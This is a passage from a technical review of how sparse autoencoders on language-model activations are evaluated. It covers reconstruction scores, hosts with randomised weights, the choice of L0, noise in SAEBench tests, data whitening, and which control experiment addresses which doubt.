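| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 |
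| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 |

Variance explained ranks the four designs correctly here, but the scores themselves are misleading, since a score of 80% goes with an average similarity of only 0.32. TopK's lead on synthetic data is also a weak reason to prefer it in practice, because on Gemma-2-2B its frozen versions were as competitive as those of the other designs.

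### Host models with random weights

A different doubt is whether the latents reflect anything the host learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, kept the SAE training normal and randomised the host. They used Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained TopK SAEs with $k = 32$ and $n = 64d$ on 100 million tokens. They compared each trained host with four variants:

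- **Step 0:** the public weights of the model before any training.
- **Re-randomised:** Gaussian noise in place of every weight matrix, with the same mean and variance as the trained matrix.
- **Re-randomised except embeddings:** the same, but with the trained matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back.
- **Control:** the trained weights, but with a new random vector as input at every position, so that the same word never has the same embedding twice.

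Variance explained was broadly similar for trained and randomised hosts at every size, but often far lower for the control. The re-randomised hosts resembled the trained ones more closely than the step-0 hosts did. Heap and colleagues suggest this is because re-randomising preserves the scale of the trained weights.

The interpretability scores also did not separate trained from randomised hosts. In this version of the test, a language model sees texts with some tokens marked and judges whether the marks fit the latent's description. Scores rose with host size for every variant except the control, possibly because the larger hosts had SAEs with more latents, and those latents can be more specific. In the trained Pythia-6.9B, scores fell in the later layers.

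Loss recovered can't be used for this comparison. A random host predicts text badly whether it receives the original activation, the reconstruction or zeros, so the ratio compares meaningless differences in loss. For the trained hosts, Heap and colleagues found values similar to those of other published SAEs.

The comparison doesn't correct the similar scores for variance explained to account for PC1's share of the variance. PC1 holds up to 93% of the variance in the middle layers of the trained Pythia-160M but only 4 to 5% in untrained copies. If both hosts had a total FVU of 0.05, the content FVU would be about 0.05 in the untrained host and could be as high as 0.71 in the trained one. Equal total scores may therefore mean that the trained host's activations are much harder to reconstruct. Any such comparison should include the content FVU, even when it follows a single host across training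 checkpoints.

### Why an untrained host gives sparse activations

Text is already sparse in the sense that each position holds one token from a vocabulary of about 50,000. A host model with random weights gives each token a fixed random vector, and its layers preserve much of that vector, so an SAE can reconstruct a large part of the activation by identifying the token. From Pythia-410M upwards, these SAEs have at least 65,536 latents, more than one for every token in the vocabulary.

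The latents of the randomised hosts fit this account. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation spreads over different tokens. In randomised hosts, latents stayed concentrated on one or a few tokens at every depth, such as the Pythia-6.9B latents for "trainers", "papers" and "small". In trained hosts, the spread grew with depth. Latents from the control, which removes the fixed link between a token and its vector, were hard to interpret.

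Random layers also preserve sparse structure. Suppose an activation is $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where $z$ holds a few active features, $D$ their directions and $\varepsilon$ some noise. Multiplying by a weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon.$$

The same few features are active, only with different directions, so an SAE can still find a sparse description.

Non-linear layers may add sparsity. Heap and colleagues passed synthetic data and word vectors through a small random MLP and trained SAEs on its inputs and outputs. For the word vectors, SAEs trained on the outputs needed less activity to explain the same share of variance than SAEs trained on the inputs. In the synthetic test, replacing the inputs with Gaussian noise made the outputs only slightly harder to describe sparsely. Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserved or added sparsity matters more in a full transformer.

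Their conclusion is limited to average scores. They say that SAEs on trained models may capture more than SAEs on randomly initialised ones, and their data support this. For Pythia-6.9B, only the trained model yielded latents that were both active on many different tokens and easy to explain. Reporting the spread over tokens alongside the interpretability score shows this difference, which the average score does not.

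### When the wrong L0 rewards the wrong dictionary

The first section described a synthetic test in which an SAE with too low an L0 got a lower error than the true features did. To see how this can happen, suppose a host has two features, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Half of the tokens have only the first feature and half have both, so the activations are (1, 0) and (1, 1). The SAE has no biases and can use only one latent per token. With the true features as its dictionary, it makes a squared error of 1 on every token that has both. If it replaces (0, 1) with the mixture (0.71, 0.71), it reconstructs every token exactly.

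Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when L0 is below the true number of active features in their model, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the expected error, so gradient descent moves away from it. They confirmed this by starting an SAE at the correct dictionary for a model with two active features on average and training it at an L0 of 1.8. Each latent picked up a part of the features that tended to occur with its own. When features tended to exclude each other, the latents picked up negative parts of those features instead.

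Setting L0 too high also produces mixed latents, but many latents stay correct, whereas setting it too low degrades every latent. The damage from too low an L0 is hard to undo. An SAE that started at an L0 of 2 and went up to the correct value of 11 kept many wrong features, while one that started at 20 and came down to 11 learned the right ones.

Reconstruction error falls as L0 rises, so the reconstruction curve can't be used to find the right L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso instead average the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder directions. Latents that mix the same features point in similar directions, so the average should be lowest near the correct L0, as it was in the synthetic tests. On layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1B, the average rose sharply as L0 fell below about 200. Probing with labelled concepts also worked best near that value, whereas many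 public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

They describe the measure as better at ruling out a bad L0 than at finding the best one, because its minimum can be very broad. An L0 of 200 doesn't carry over to small hosts, which need their own sweep over L0. In a host with 512 dimensions, 200 would be 39% of $d$, and the coordinate axes alone would explain 86% of the variance in normally distributed data.

### The reliability of the alternatives

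If reconstruction can mislead, the obvious response is to score the latents directly. SAEBench, the suite by Karvonen and colleagues, does this with probing, automated interpretability, RAVEL and several other tests. Two of them remove latents from the activation and see how classifiers respond:

- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** trains a classifier on data where two attributes always occur together, such as being a doctor and being male. It then measures how much of the bias disappears when the latents for the unwanted attribute are set to zero.
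- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** sets the latents for one class to zero and measures how much more this damages the classifier for that class than the classifiers for others.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) measured the noise in these benchmarks by scoring one public SAE for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B five times with different random seeds. The last column gives the smallest difference between two single runs that is significant at the 95% level.

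| Test | Mean score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Probing on 113 datasets, five latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Probing on 5 datasets, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The trained SAE and the best frozen one differ by 0.029 in one-latent probing, which is below the threshold for that test. A single pair of runs couldn't have resolved a gap this small, which is another reason not to conclude that the two are equal.

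Chanin also tracked the scores during training. With 500 latents removed, SCR and TPP both got worse as the SAEs trained, so by these scores an untrained SAE would be the best choice. At SCR's standard setting of 10 latents, SCR also fell during training for two of four SAEs.

The third check used synthetic activations with 16,384 known features. Across 35 trained SAEs, scores from probing with four latents had a rank correlation of 0.76 with how well the decoder matched the true features. TPP's correlation was about zero at the standard setting. SCR's was 0.65 when 10 latents were removed and −0.64 when 500 were removed. Even with 10 removed, SCR ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of the trained ones. Probing with 16 latents gave almost every trained SAE a score above 0.99 on single features, although their match with the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

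Chanin recommends dropping SCR and TPP altogether. Karvonen and colleagues used this kind of test to find that hierarchical SAEs such as Matryoshka are better at isolating an unwanted correlation on Gemma-2-2B (see the previous section). Their result therefore needs confirmation from a different kind of test.

### Worse reconstruction with better probing

Whitening, introduced earlier as a remedy for dead latents, also affects how well latents detect concepts. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, trained SAEs with and without it on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. They converted each SAE's output back to the original space before computing the loss, so whitening changed the encoder's input and the scale of the latents but not the error that training minimises. The table gives averages over both models and all settings.

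| Measure | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Loss recovered | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.990 | 0.968 |
| Probing, one latent | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| SCR, 20 latents removed | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| TPP, 20 latents removed | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

Sarawatula and Klindt call the drop in reconstruction modest, at about 5% of the variance explained. It looks larger when measured by the error that remains. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) rises by 22% for the ReLU SAEs and 26% for the TopK SAEs, and the part of the loss that the SAEs fail to recover more than doubles for both.

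The gain in probing is probably real, since it exceeds Chanin's noise threshold for single runs and is an average over many SAEs. The gains in SCR and TPP are significant only for ReLU, and Chanin's results give little reason to trust either test. The often-quoted 372% improvement in TPP is relative to a score of 0.021, which is close to zero.

Their explanation is that strong correlations between dimensions can make the sparsest dictionary a wrong one. In a two-dimensional simulation, they tried every pair of dictionary directions and found that the sparsest dictionaries matched the true features only with whitening. The explanation is plausible for real activations, but those have 2,304 dimensions and the simulation had only two.

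### What reconstruction scores do better

Chanin's audit also contains the best argument for keeping reconstruction metrics. He trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each and tested which of 34 metrics reliably distinguished the variants. Only seven did, and four of them were reconstruction metrics. The others were RAVEL and two versions of probing on 113 datasets. Squared error separated the variants more clearly than any test of the latents. On several of the remaining metrics, a different variant scored best for each seed.

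SAEs differ consistently on squared error, which is unsurprising because training minimises it directly. This consistency shows that the measure is precise, but not that it is valid, since it can still favour the wrong dictionary when L0 is too low. Still, a measure must be precise to guide small design choices.

Reconstruction scores also help detect failed training, which may have little effect on interpretability scores. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-1B with 1 million tokens instead of 1 billion. Variance explained and loss recovered were much lower, while interpretability in the earliest layers was only slightly lower. Their tiny SAE, with $n = 2d$ and $k = 4$, was clearly worse on both reconstruction measures but scored similarly to the full-sized SAEs on interpretability.

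These metrics need no labelled data and no second language model, so they take little enough compute to run throughout training. They also measure how much the SAE fails to reconstruct, which tests of individual latents do not. An SAE that explains 57% of the variance may have thousands of latents with convincing descriptions, but those descriptions don't cover the other 43%. If the behaviour under study depends on that part, the researcher will find plausible latents and miss the relevant ones.

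### Choosing a control

Training each frozen baseline takes about as much compute as training the SAE itself, roughly 12 hours on one A100 GPU in the Gemma-2-2B experiments. Few projects can run every control, so researchers should choose controls that address the doubt that matters most for their claim.

| Doubt | Control | Result that supports the doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The score comes from $k$ and $n$ alone | Frozen decoder with uniform directions | The trained SAE explains little more variance |
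| The score comes from the activations' covariance | Frozen decoder with covariance-matched directions | The trained SAE explains little more variance |
| Random latents would seem just as interpretable | Frozen encoder, scored on the same interpretability test | A similar share of its latents scores highly |
| The latents reflect the text and not what the host learned | Re-randomised host, with content FVU and the spread over tokens | Both hosts give similar scores and mostly single-token latents |
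| L0 is too low, so latents mix features | Sweep over L0, with decoder similarity and probing | Similarity falls and probing improves at a higher L0 |
| The design can't find features even when they exist | Synthetic activations with known features | Low similarity to the true features despite a good FVU |
| An improvement on a feature test is noise | Repeated scoring and several training seeds | The improvement is no larger than the spread between runs |
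| The latents are interpretable but leave out what matters | Content FVU and the splice test on relevant prompts | A large content FVU or a large added loss |
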